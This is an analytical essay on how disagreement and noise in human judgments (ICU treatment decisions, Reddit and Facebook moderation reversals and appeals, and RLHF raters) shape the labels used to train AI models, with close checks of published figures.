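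*Burying our mistakes* (Graham, 2020) describes how this can mislead research. After a severe brain injury, doctors may test whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of the nerves. Patients with no response tend to do badly, but in many studies of this test, doctors had withdrawn treatment from some patients, which may have caused part of the correlation. Doctors who read those studies may then withdraw treatment from more patients with the same result. A model trained on hospital records to predict death would learn the effect of these decisions as if it were an effect of the injury.

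Doctors' forecasts seem too pessimistic. Gresiuk and Joffe cite a Canadian study of 341 adults in intensive care. A doctor had given each of them less than a 10% chance of surviving intensive care at least once, but 29% survived, even though such forecasts made doctors more likely to withdraw treatment.

Graham cites an estimate from cardiac arrest research that 26% of patients whose treatment was withdrawn within 72 hours would have lived, and that 64% of those survivors would have made a good recovery. A "good" recovery includes people who can walk but need some help. By this estimate, out of 100 such patients, about 74 would have died anyway, 17 would have recovered well and 9 would have survived with worse disabilities.

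Doctors who think recovery is impossible can learn from numbers like these that they are wrong. But two doctors who accept every figure can still disagree about whether a 17% chance of a good recovery is worth a 9% chance of living in a condition the patient would hate and a probable death after more days of treatment.

Doctors can also disagree about a patient's prognosis but agree about what to do. In a survey that Graham describes, 455 specialists considered the same hypothetical patient. About a third expected an unfavourable outcome after a year, a third did not, and a third were neutral. Yet 80% would have been uncomfortable recommending withdrawing life support.

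Researchers could borrow the method used to study New York's bail judges. If patients are assigned to doctors almost at random, comparing survival rates would show how many more patients die under doctors who withdraw treatment readily. But this comparison would count every survivor as a success, including people who would have refused the treatment.

### The patient's values as the target

In intensive care, most of the consequences of a decision fall on the patient, which is a strong reason to weigh the tradeoffs as the patient would. This differs from a judge's tradeoff between liberty and safety, which also affects the public.

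Wilkinson argues that doctors who know their colleagues disagree with them about the ethics of a treatment should seriously consider that they may be wrong. When there is real moral uncertainty, the patient's values should guide the decision. Justice is another reason to follow the patient's values, because treatment should not depend on who happens to be on duty. Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu (2015), in *In Favour of Medical Dissensus*, had already argued that it is a mistake to require professionals to agree before limiting treatment. On this view, a model trained on the majority's decisions has the wrong target, even if it predicts them accurately.

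Wilkinson describes the case of Miss B, a paralysed British woman who asked her doctors to disconnect her ventilator. Psychiatrists found her competent to decide, but the intensive-care doctors declined and treated her against her wishes for more than a year, until a court ruled in her favour in 2002. A model trained on those doctors' decisions would have learned to refuse requests like hers.

The argument is weaker when a patient demands treatment. Wilkinson notes that patients are not usually thought to have a right to whatever treatment they want, although he thinks doctors should generally provide a treatment if their colleagues would. In 2008, three Canadian doctors refused to care for Samuel Golubchuk, an 84-year-old man with brain damage and multiple organ failure, whose family wanted treatment to continue. When beds are scarce, continuing such treatment may harm other patients, so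 the decision can't be based on one patient's values alone.

Most intensive-care patients also can't communicate their wishes, and many have never written them down. When the prognosis after a severe brain injury is uncertain, Graham proposes treating such patients aggressively at first and withdrawing treatment once they clearly won't recover to a level they would accept. An early decision to withhold treatment can't be undone if the patient dies.

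The main danger is that the patient may stabilize in a condition they would find unacceptable, and by then switching off a ventilator would no longer let them die quickly. Graham responds that doctors should then be willing to withdraw artificial feeding and hydration as well. The proposal therefore still depends on someone judging what the patient would have accepted.

Young children have no earlier wishes about treatment, so their parents and doctors usually decide together what is in the child's best interests. A model trained on these decisions would learn a mixture of the parents' values and those of the doctor on duty.

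## Content moderators who reverse one another

A removed comment is easy to restore, so moderators' logs contain many decisions that someone later reversed. Each reversal could reflect a different view of when free speech should give way to protection from harm. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied reversals on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate separate communities, each with its own rules.

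Some communities publish their moderation logs. The researchers chose 24 very active ones, many of them political or controversial, and collected five years of decisions to approve or remove content. They stopped at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderated. The data cover 4,272,178 actions on about 3.7 million comments. People took 56% of the actions, and bots, such as programs that remove any comment containing a listed word, took 44%.

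Alipour and colleagues treat a comment and all the actions on it as one case, which they call disputed if at least two moderators were involved and the actions conflict. For instance, a bot removes a comment, one person restores it, and another removes it again. If a single moderator removes a comment and later restores it, the case doesn't count as disputed, so the definition leaves out the most direct signs of occasion noise.

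### How many cases moderators dispute

In Alipour and colleagues' data, 578,251 of the 4,272,178 actions (13.54%) belonged to disputed cases. Every disputed case has at least two actions, so there were at most about 289,000 such cases, or under 8% of the comments. Alipour and colleagues write that moderators dispute one in seven cases, but that is the share of actions.

The paper's figures on bot involvement also seem inconsistent. It states that 54% of disputed cases involve only people and 46% involve a bot, but also that 87% began with a bot and ended with a person. A case that involves only people must begin and end with a person, and only 7.79% of disputed cases did.

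The 54% is almost certainly the share of actions in disputed cases that people took. Suppose every disputed case had exactly two actions. People would have taken one action in the 87% of cases that ran from bot to person, both in the 7.79% that ran from person to person, one in the 0.73% that ran from person to bot, and none in the rest:

(0.87 × 1 + 0.0779 × 2 + 0.0073 × 1) / 2 = 0.52

That is close to 54%, and a few longer cases could account for the difference. If this reading is right, a bot took part in at least 92% of disputed cases, and disputes among people alone affected at most 0.6% of all the comments. (People also contradicted each other in some of the cases that a bot started.)

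Moderators may disagree more often than the logged reversals suggest. Undisputed comments received at most about 1.1 actions each on average, so few of them had a recorded second opinion. Unlike in a noise audit, a second moderator may act only because something has drawn attention to the comment. The logs don't show how many other decisions a colleague would have reversed.

### What the disputes are about

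In 93% of the cases where a person reversed a bot, the bot had removed a comment and the person restored it in the next action. One filter for racist words removed a comment whose writer had jokingly called themselves a "europoor". Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", which was filtered as part of a ban on transgender topics. A keyword filter makes the same mistake every time, so these errors are bias rather than noise. Some reversals may not be corrections. According to one bot's message, moderators were filtering all comments by default because they feared intervention by Reddit's staff, so a person who approved one of those comments wasn't disagreeing with anyone.

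Moderators or bots recorded a usable reason for about 594,000 comments. After setting aside actions on whole discussions, the researchers compared the reasons in disputed and undisputed cases. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community descending on another to disrupt it) were also more common in disputed cases. Formatting rules accounted for almost 11% of undisputed cases and caused few disputes. This makes sense because anyone can check a title's length, while whether a comment is trolling depends on what the writer meant.

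Some rules may produce disputes only because the filters that enforce them are bad. In gaming communities such as r/KotakuInAction, 61% of cases under rules about content were disputed, probably because of crude keyword filters. In political communities, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when the writers were describing themselves, but people rarely reversed those removals. A low rate of disputes can therefore mean that people are leaving mistakes uncorrected.

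### Senior moderators

Across 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions, moderators who reversed someone else had been in the role an average of 51 days longer than the person they reversed (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators.

The gap is small for a group whose members joined over more than a decade, and the researchers knew the joining dates of only about 60% of the human moderators. Authority could also explain the gap. If junior moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones, senior moderators will do more of the reversing even if their decisions are no better. Without an independent standard for the right decision, the researchers can't tell from the logs whether senior moderators reverse more decisions because they judge better or because junior moderators defer to them.

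### Language models and the last action

When Alipour and colleagues tested language models, they treated the last action in each case as the correct answer because it was the decision that stood. They drew 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed, with equal numbers ending in approval and removal. The models received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, but not the surrounding conversation.

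The models were Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Qwen3 32B (April 2025), GPT-5 mini (August 2025) and a version of Gemini Flash. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved |
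|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The models did no better than chance on disputes between human moderators. But they did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, so disagreement isn't the only thing that makes a case hard to predict. Bots sometimes remove comments because the account is new or unpopular, and a model given only the comment can't detect that.

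Alipour and colleagues call the disputed cases "inherently harder" and describe work on improving the models as "unpromising". Their main evidence is a measure of how much the text of a comment helps a trained classifier to predict the decision, in bits:

log₂(probability of the decision given the comment) − log₂(probability of the decision without it)

Moderators removed one cheerful comment about buying something while at work. It scored −2.41, meaning that the classifier, starting from even odds, gave removal a probability of only about 9%. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, and it too was given only the comment, so the result doesn't show that a current model with the whole conversation would fail.

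Treating the last action on a comment as the correct answer also affects what a model learns. For most comments, the last action is the only one, so the model learns from one moderator's or bot's unreviewed decision. The removals for "idiot" would teach a model to remove similar comments. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had acted on a whole discussion, so harmless comments from a removed discussion would become examples of what to remove.

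When moderators disagree, the label depends on who acts last. Suppose three of a community's five moderators would keep a comment and two would remove it. If the last to act is equally likely to be any of the five, the label has a 40% chance of being "remove". If senior moderators usually have the final word, the model will learn their values as if they were the community's. A developer could avoid some of this by keeping the full sequence of actions and who took each one, instead of a single label.

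### Complaints and appeals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions on commercial platforms, first through the platform and then through an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

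Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that from January to June 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals, and restored 786,034 items.

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Restorations per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55 |
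| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35 |

Facebook was more likely to reverse itself on nudity and spam, where machines made nearly all the removals, than on bullying or violence, where people made most of them. Meta doesn't report how often one person reversed another, so these figures don't measure noise among its moderators.

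Users often complained about removals for hateful conduct, but Facebook seldom reversed them. Most of the removals may have been correct, or the second review may have used the same interpretation of the rules as the first. Users who wanted Facebook to remove someone else's content succeeded even less often, in 9.8% of 1.94 million complaints.

Independent reviewers disagreed with the platforms much more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes the centre handled between April 2025 and March 2026, mostly about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The centre's staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. They reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. The rate was 52% when the platform had removed content, 63% when it had left content up, and 35% for account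 suspensions, of which there were far fewer.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody had reviewed the content.

Almost half of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left up hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with the user in 70% of them. In the other cases, the rate was 48%. Three organisations that campaign on such issues supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. Some groups use their submissions to build evidence of wider problems, which gives them a strong reason to choose clear violations.

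Appeals Centre Europe also overturned 45% of removals for hate speech, so platforms may err in both directions. The figures don't show how often they err, because users may mainly appeal the mistakes. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and platforms had implemented only a handful of the more than 1,000 decisions in the campaigners' cases. A model trained on the platforms' final decisions would therefore learn little from these reviews.

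### Why appeals overstate the error rate

People are more likely to appeal when they think the decision was wrong, so reversal rates among appeals are usually higher than the error rate across all decisions. Meta estimates in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that about 91% of all Facebook enforcement actions worldwide were correct in the first half of 2026.

Suppose the same error rate had applied to Facebook's European removals a year earlier. Of every 1,000 removals, 90 would have been wrong. Users appealed 95 and won 33. If every appeal was decided correctly, users appealed 33 of the 90 wrong removals, or 37%, but only 62 of the 910 correct ones, or 7%. Mistakes would then make up 35% of appealed removals, compared with 9% of all removals. A model trained only on appeals would greatly overestimate how often removals are mistakes.

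Dividing the restorations by all removals gives 3.3%, which is too low because it leaves out the 57 wrong removals that nobody successfully challenged. The calculation is approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals and, as Meta acknowledges, not every restoration corrects an error.

The 91% estimate is also limited because it measures agreement with another set of human decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the content again, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. The estimate can't reveal a bias that Meta's reviewers share, and it doesn't cover harmful content that Facebook left up. Meta also trains its moderation systems on reviewers' labels, so those systems could learn any shared bias.

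### When a rule permits more than one decision

O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that a rule can leave room for opposite decisions, so a moderator who reverses another isn't necessarily correcting a mistake. The Reddit community r/AskReddit, for example, bans questions that seek professional advice. If someone asks what helped other people to sleep after a divorce, one moderator might remove the question as a request for medical advice, while another might keep it as an invitation to share experiences. If the first moderator's decision becomes the correct answer, a model that approves the question is marked wrong, even though the rule arguably allows the question.

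O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at Reddit, propose checking whether the rules can justify a decision instead of whether it matches a past one. They give a second language model, the auditor, the content, the rules, relevant past decisions and the moderation model's proposed decision. The auditor first explains its reasoning and cites a rule. It then answers whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and finally rates the proposed decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. Two measures follow:

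Defensibility Index = decisions rated clearly or plausibly defensible / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In a sample of 19,899 decisions that deliberately included many contested cases, the moderation model had an F1 score of 54.3% against the human labels, but a Defensibility Index of 87.3%. The model disagreed with the human moderators on 6,760 decisions, and the auditor judged the model's decision defensible in 80.6% of these.

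O'Herlihy and Català emphasize the 33-point gap between the two scores, but F1 is a poor comparison because it doesn't count content that the model correctly leaves up. The model agreed with the moderators on 66% of decisions, so the gap between agreement and defensibility is closer to 21 points.

### Whether the auditor excuses too much

In one test, the auditor and a program that checks citations caught 115 of 123 decisions that had been switched to the opposite action, but they missed 23 of 77 decisions with unsound justifications. The justifications they missed tended to cite real rules about subjective matters, where a wrong decision is easiest to defend.

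The auditor is also only moderately sensitive to disagreement with people. It rejected 19% of the decisions that contradicted the human moderator and, according to the published totals, about 9% of those that matched. The argument that rules permit several decisions doesn't explain all the disagreements it accepted. It marked the opposite decision as also possible in 24.9% of the whole sample, or about 4,950 cases, but it accepted 5,449 disagreements. In at least about 500 of these, it must therefore have found no support in the rules for the human's decision. Some of those moderators may have made mistakes, while others may have been enforcing an unwritten community norm. A model that ignores such a norm can score well on defensibility and still decide against the community's values.

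Approvals are especially easy to defend, because the auditor only has to find that no rule forbids the content. When a model leaves up something that a moderator removed, a lenient auditor can usually excuse the model's decision.

O'Herlihy and Català gave the auditor more detailed rules for 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit. The Defensibility Index was 97.4% with only the rules' titles and 98.1% with the full text, including exceptions and examples. The number of indefensible decisions fell from 962 to 722, even though detailed rules should make some decisions harder to justify. The original decisions may have been good, but an auditor that could justify almost any decision would produce similar results.

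The auditor's own judgments are also noisy. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of which they had chosen because its earlier answers had changed. In 44 cases, it rated the same decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs. O'Herlihy and Català attribute this mainly to ambiguity in the rules, because making the model's output more random changed the pattern very little. Even so, whether the index counts a decision as defensible in such a case depends partly on chance.

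A comparison with people offers limited reassurance about the auditor. For 30 cases, the ratings of 121 people had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. Two sets of ratings can correlate even if one is consistently more lenient, so this result doesn't show whether the auditor excuses too much. A bias towards the moderation model would raise its Defensibility Index, although O'Herlihy and Català argue that an auditor with this bias would have given the model a low one.

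Even a perfect auditor would not detect noise among defensible decisions. If the rules allow moderators either to keep or to remove a comment, a moderator who tosses a coin every time will score 100% on the audit. Two users who post the same comment could receive opposite decisions, and both would count as correct.

The Ambiguity Index is more useful for finding where this could happen. In the r/AskReddit experiment, it fell from 18.2% with rule titles alone to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full rules. For removals, it fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. Clearer rules could therefore prevent some disagreements, although whoever writes the exceptions decides which values take priority in those cases. O'Herlihy and Català defend some vagueness as deliberate, because broad principles can cover situations that nobody foresaw. They suggest automating decisions only in communities with a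 Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%, and leaving the rest to people. In their data, this would have automated 78.6% of decisions.

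## People who rate the answers of language models

A language model asked about household poisons can answer in full, answer in part with a warning, or refuse. Developers teach models which to do partly by paying people to compare answers. Like content moderators, these raters often have to weigh usefulness to one person against risk to others.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, one for each pair. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these comparisons by minimizing log loss, which is lower when the model gives the rater's choice a higher probability.

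If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other, it gives that choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the scores towards the raters' order. The raters' reasons don't affect the loss, so someone who prefers a refusal because the full answer is dangerous changes the scores in the same way as someone who prefers it because the full answer is too long.

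When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI put helpfulness first in training but asked raters to put the other two first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explained that a different priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harm separately, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In some conversations, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm, but later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harm. Raters never had to say how much risk a more helpful answer was worth. In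 a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison, the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm probably depends partly on how many of each the developer happened to collect.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.45 and 0.55. Anthropic's raters agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, but this isn't directly comparable to agreement among raters.

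Agreement between raters and researchers can rise quickly when they work closely together. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety ratings, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92% in two months. They had disagreed about answers on sensitive topics such as gun control. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria, so they changed them and discussed raters' questions almost daily. Agreement may have risen because raters made fewer mistakes or because they learned to apply the researchers' views on gun control.

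### Written principles and feedback from models

Reports on major models almost entirely stopped describing raters' backgrounds or training after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025). The early agreement rates may therefore be a poor guide to the people who rate current models.

Language models now do some of the ranking, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes as a major new trend. This is much cheaper than paying people, and early studies found the results about as good or better. In one version, constitutional AI, the model applies written principles that people have chosen. This avoids disagreement between raters, but the model's interpretation of a word like "harmful" still comes from the human writing it was trained on.

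A model can also agree with the average rating more closely than most raters do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 online workers rated 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. On a scale similar to kappa, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 for agreement with the average human rating, while individual workers scored 0.32 for agreement with the average of the others. Both random error and considered minority opinions lower the workers' score, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's judgment was better.

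Human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency within individual raters, using two datasets that record who gave each rating. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

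In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where they had to accept looser matches, the figure was 36%.

These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had exactly the same prompt and answer, so the raters may have had a reason to change their scores in the other 71. The researchers also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger set of pairs matched by prompt. PRISM users scored several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of those pairs probably contain different answers.

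Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | One rater's scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way |
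| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | An answer that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

The researchers assigned the categories using their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, which largely follows from that method. Some of these raters may have had a reason to change their scores. For example, one person scored the same "You're welcome!" message 100 and then 50. The message referred to earlier advice about investing, so the person may have been scoring the advice.

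Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, too few to show how consistently people judge such questions. All 44 were chosen because the scores differed, so they don't give a rate of occasion noise without the number of identical pairs that received similar scores.

Three pairs of requests in PluriHarms asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That gap is hard to explain by the person's values. In another pair, one version asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asked for detailed steps. A rater could reasonably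 consider the second more dangerous, so a difference in scores there is less clearly noise.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters moves average ratings by 13.2 points and, for 18.6% of prompts, changes the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. They measured inconsistency differently, without using repeated items.

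The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all themes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

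But a careful rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose one rater gives 100 to every request that mentions self-harm, and another gives 10 to a question about warning signs, 50 to a request for a frank short story and 100 to a request for methods. The first rater's ratio for the theme is 0 and the second's is high, even if both would give the same scores again next month.

The 13.2-point figure is the difference between the average harm scores of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

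For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11%. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

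The direction of the change matters more than its size. Raters with low ratios scored requests as more harmful (the correlation was −0.65), so a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse more often. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. The measure itself could also produce this pattern, because a strict rater may give close to 100 to everything in a sensitive theme, while a permissive rater saves high scores for the worst requests. A developer who filters raters by this ratio to remove noise may unknowingly be choosing a stricter tradeoff.

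Inconsistency also depended only weakly on the individual rater. In the researchers' statistical model, demographic and psychological traits left some of the variance in the ratio unexplained. Stable differences between raters accounted for about 11% of that remaining variance, while differences between themes accounted for 51%. Removing raters is therefore an imprecise way to reduce inconsistency, which depends mostly on the theme.

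Filtering by repeated items would be better, but it would probably still remove people with real but unsettled views. The size of the change doesn't identify them, since scores differed by an average of 37 points in cases classed as non-attitudes and 33 points in cases classed as constructed preferences. Someone who sees merit on both sides of a hard tradeoff may well answer differently on different days, so a strict filter would leave only people with settled views. It would also keep someone who always interprets "helpful" as "comforting", because that person answers consistently.

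Ghafouri and colleagues recognize that partly consistent answers can still carry information, and suggest giving them less weight instead of discarding them. Whether this would produce better reward models is untested. They estimate that measuring inconsistency by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would cost only $250.

### Why raters disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement between raters in two datasets of comparisons. Four people judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five people scored each answer in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters (weighted kappa) was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

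The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes. A disagreement can have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
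| | Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answer | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreements were about matters such as length, not about conflicts between helpfulness and harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of raters' errors. However, they inferred the causes from the answers, and nobody rated the same pair twice. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, a disagreement about length is plausible, but the same rater might also choose differently on another day.

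Reward models' scores mostly failed to reflect these splits. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the gap between the scores of the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed and still 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority's choice did not solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested how often a model could tell a pair of answers that divided raters from a pair on which they agreed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard reward models were right 40% to 49% of the time and the new ones 58% to 65%, while both kinds predicted raters' choices about equally well. A developer who relied on the new models to find contested cases would still miss many of them.

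Replacing the raters with a language model can also hide their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested a model as a judge, and it picked a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where raters agreed. In contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it picked the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Using this judge would push the tradeoff towards helpfulness, whereas filtering raters by the inconsistency ratio would push it towards caution.

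### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a standard reward model learns when it lacks information that affected the ratings. They call this information hidden context. It includes who the rater was, what mood they were in and whether they were judging helpfulness or harm.

The reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

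Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about poisons: a full answer, a partial answer with a warning, and a refusal. Sixty percent prefer them in that order. The other 40% put the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| | Wins against full | Wins against partial | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
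| Partial answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The partial answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the full answer. The best-fitting scores imply that only 42% would choose the full answer over the partial one. If the developer had left out the refusal, the full answer would have received the highest reward. The result therefore depends on which answers the developer shows, as well as on the raters' values.

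A partial answer may be a good compromise, but raters who dislike it can change the outcome by answering dishonestly. If the 60% pretended to prefer a refusal to a partial answer, the partial answer's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the full answer would win.

Borda counts also ignore how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information costs 80% of students 1 point of benefit and gives the other 20% a gain of 50 points. The average gain is

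0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points

but 80% of raters will choose the answer without the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against giving too much weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Random error is much less harmful. If each answer's value to a rater varies randomly around its average, and the variation follows the same pattern for every answer, a reward model with enough data will still rank the answers by average value. The pattern can differ between answers if some are harder to judge than others. It also differs in the college example, because whether a student benefits from the grant information depends on income.

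Siththaranjan and colleagues could use Anthropic's data for a test with real ratings, because hidden context arises when one reward model learns from both the helpfulness and the harm comparisons. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched raters on helpfulness |
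|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52% | 73% |
| Harm data only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious choice | 13% | 66% |

The last model predicts a range of scores for each answer and uses the bottom 1% of that range to evaluate the answer. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices, but it also gives great weight to the most critical opinion, whatever that opinion is. If a minority of raters strongly objected to frank sex education, the method would steer a model away from it.

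### When disagreement counts as error

Suppose 60 of 100 raters think a chatbot should be allowed to quote an offensive song lyric and 40 disagree. Coyne argues that how a developer should treat the 40 depends on what the raters are there to do.

Raters may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If the designers would allow the lyric, the 40 who rejected it are mistaken. Raters may instead be giving evidence. If they disagree about whether a chatbot stated the correct dose of a drug, at least one side is wrong. But if the question is what the community finds offensive, the 60/40 split is the finding, and replacing it with the majority's answer would discard it.

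In the third role, raters have authority to decide, so the 40 were outvoted but did not make an error. Coyne thinks raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to respect their decisions. OpenAI's 40 contractors, whom it chose partly for their agreement with its researchers, would not qualify. Removing people for inconsistency would also be hard to justify in this role, since voters are allowed to change their minds.

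Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early work is closer to evidence, because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Instructions often leave the raters' role unclear. OpenAI told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Some of the disagreement between raters may come from applying different standards.

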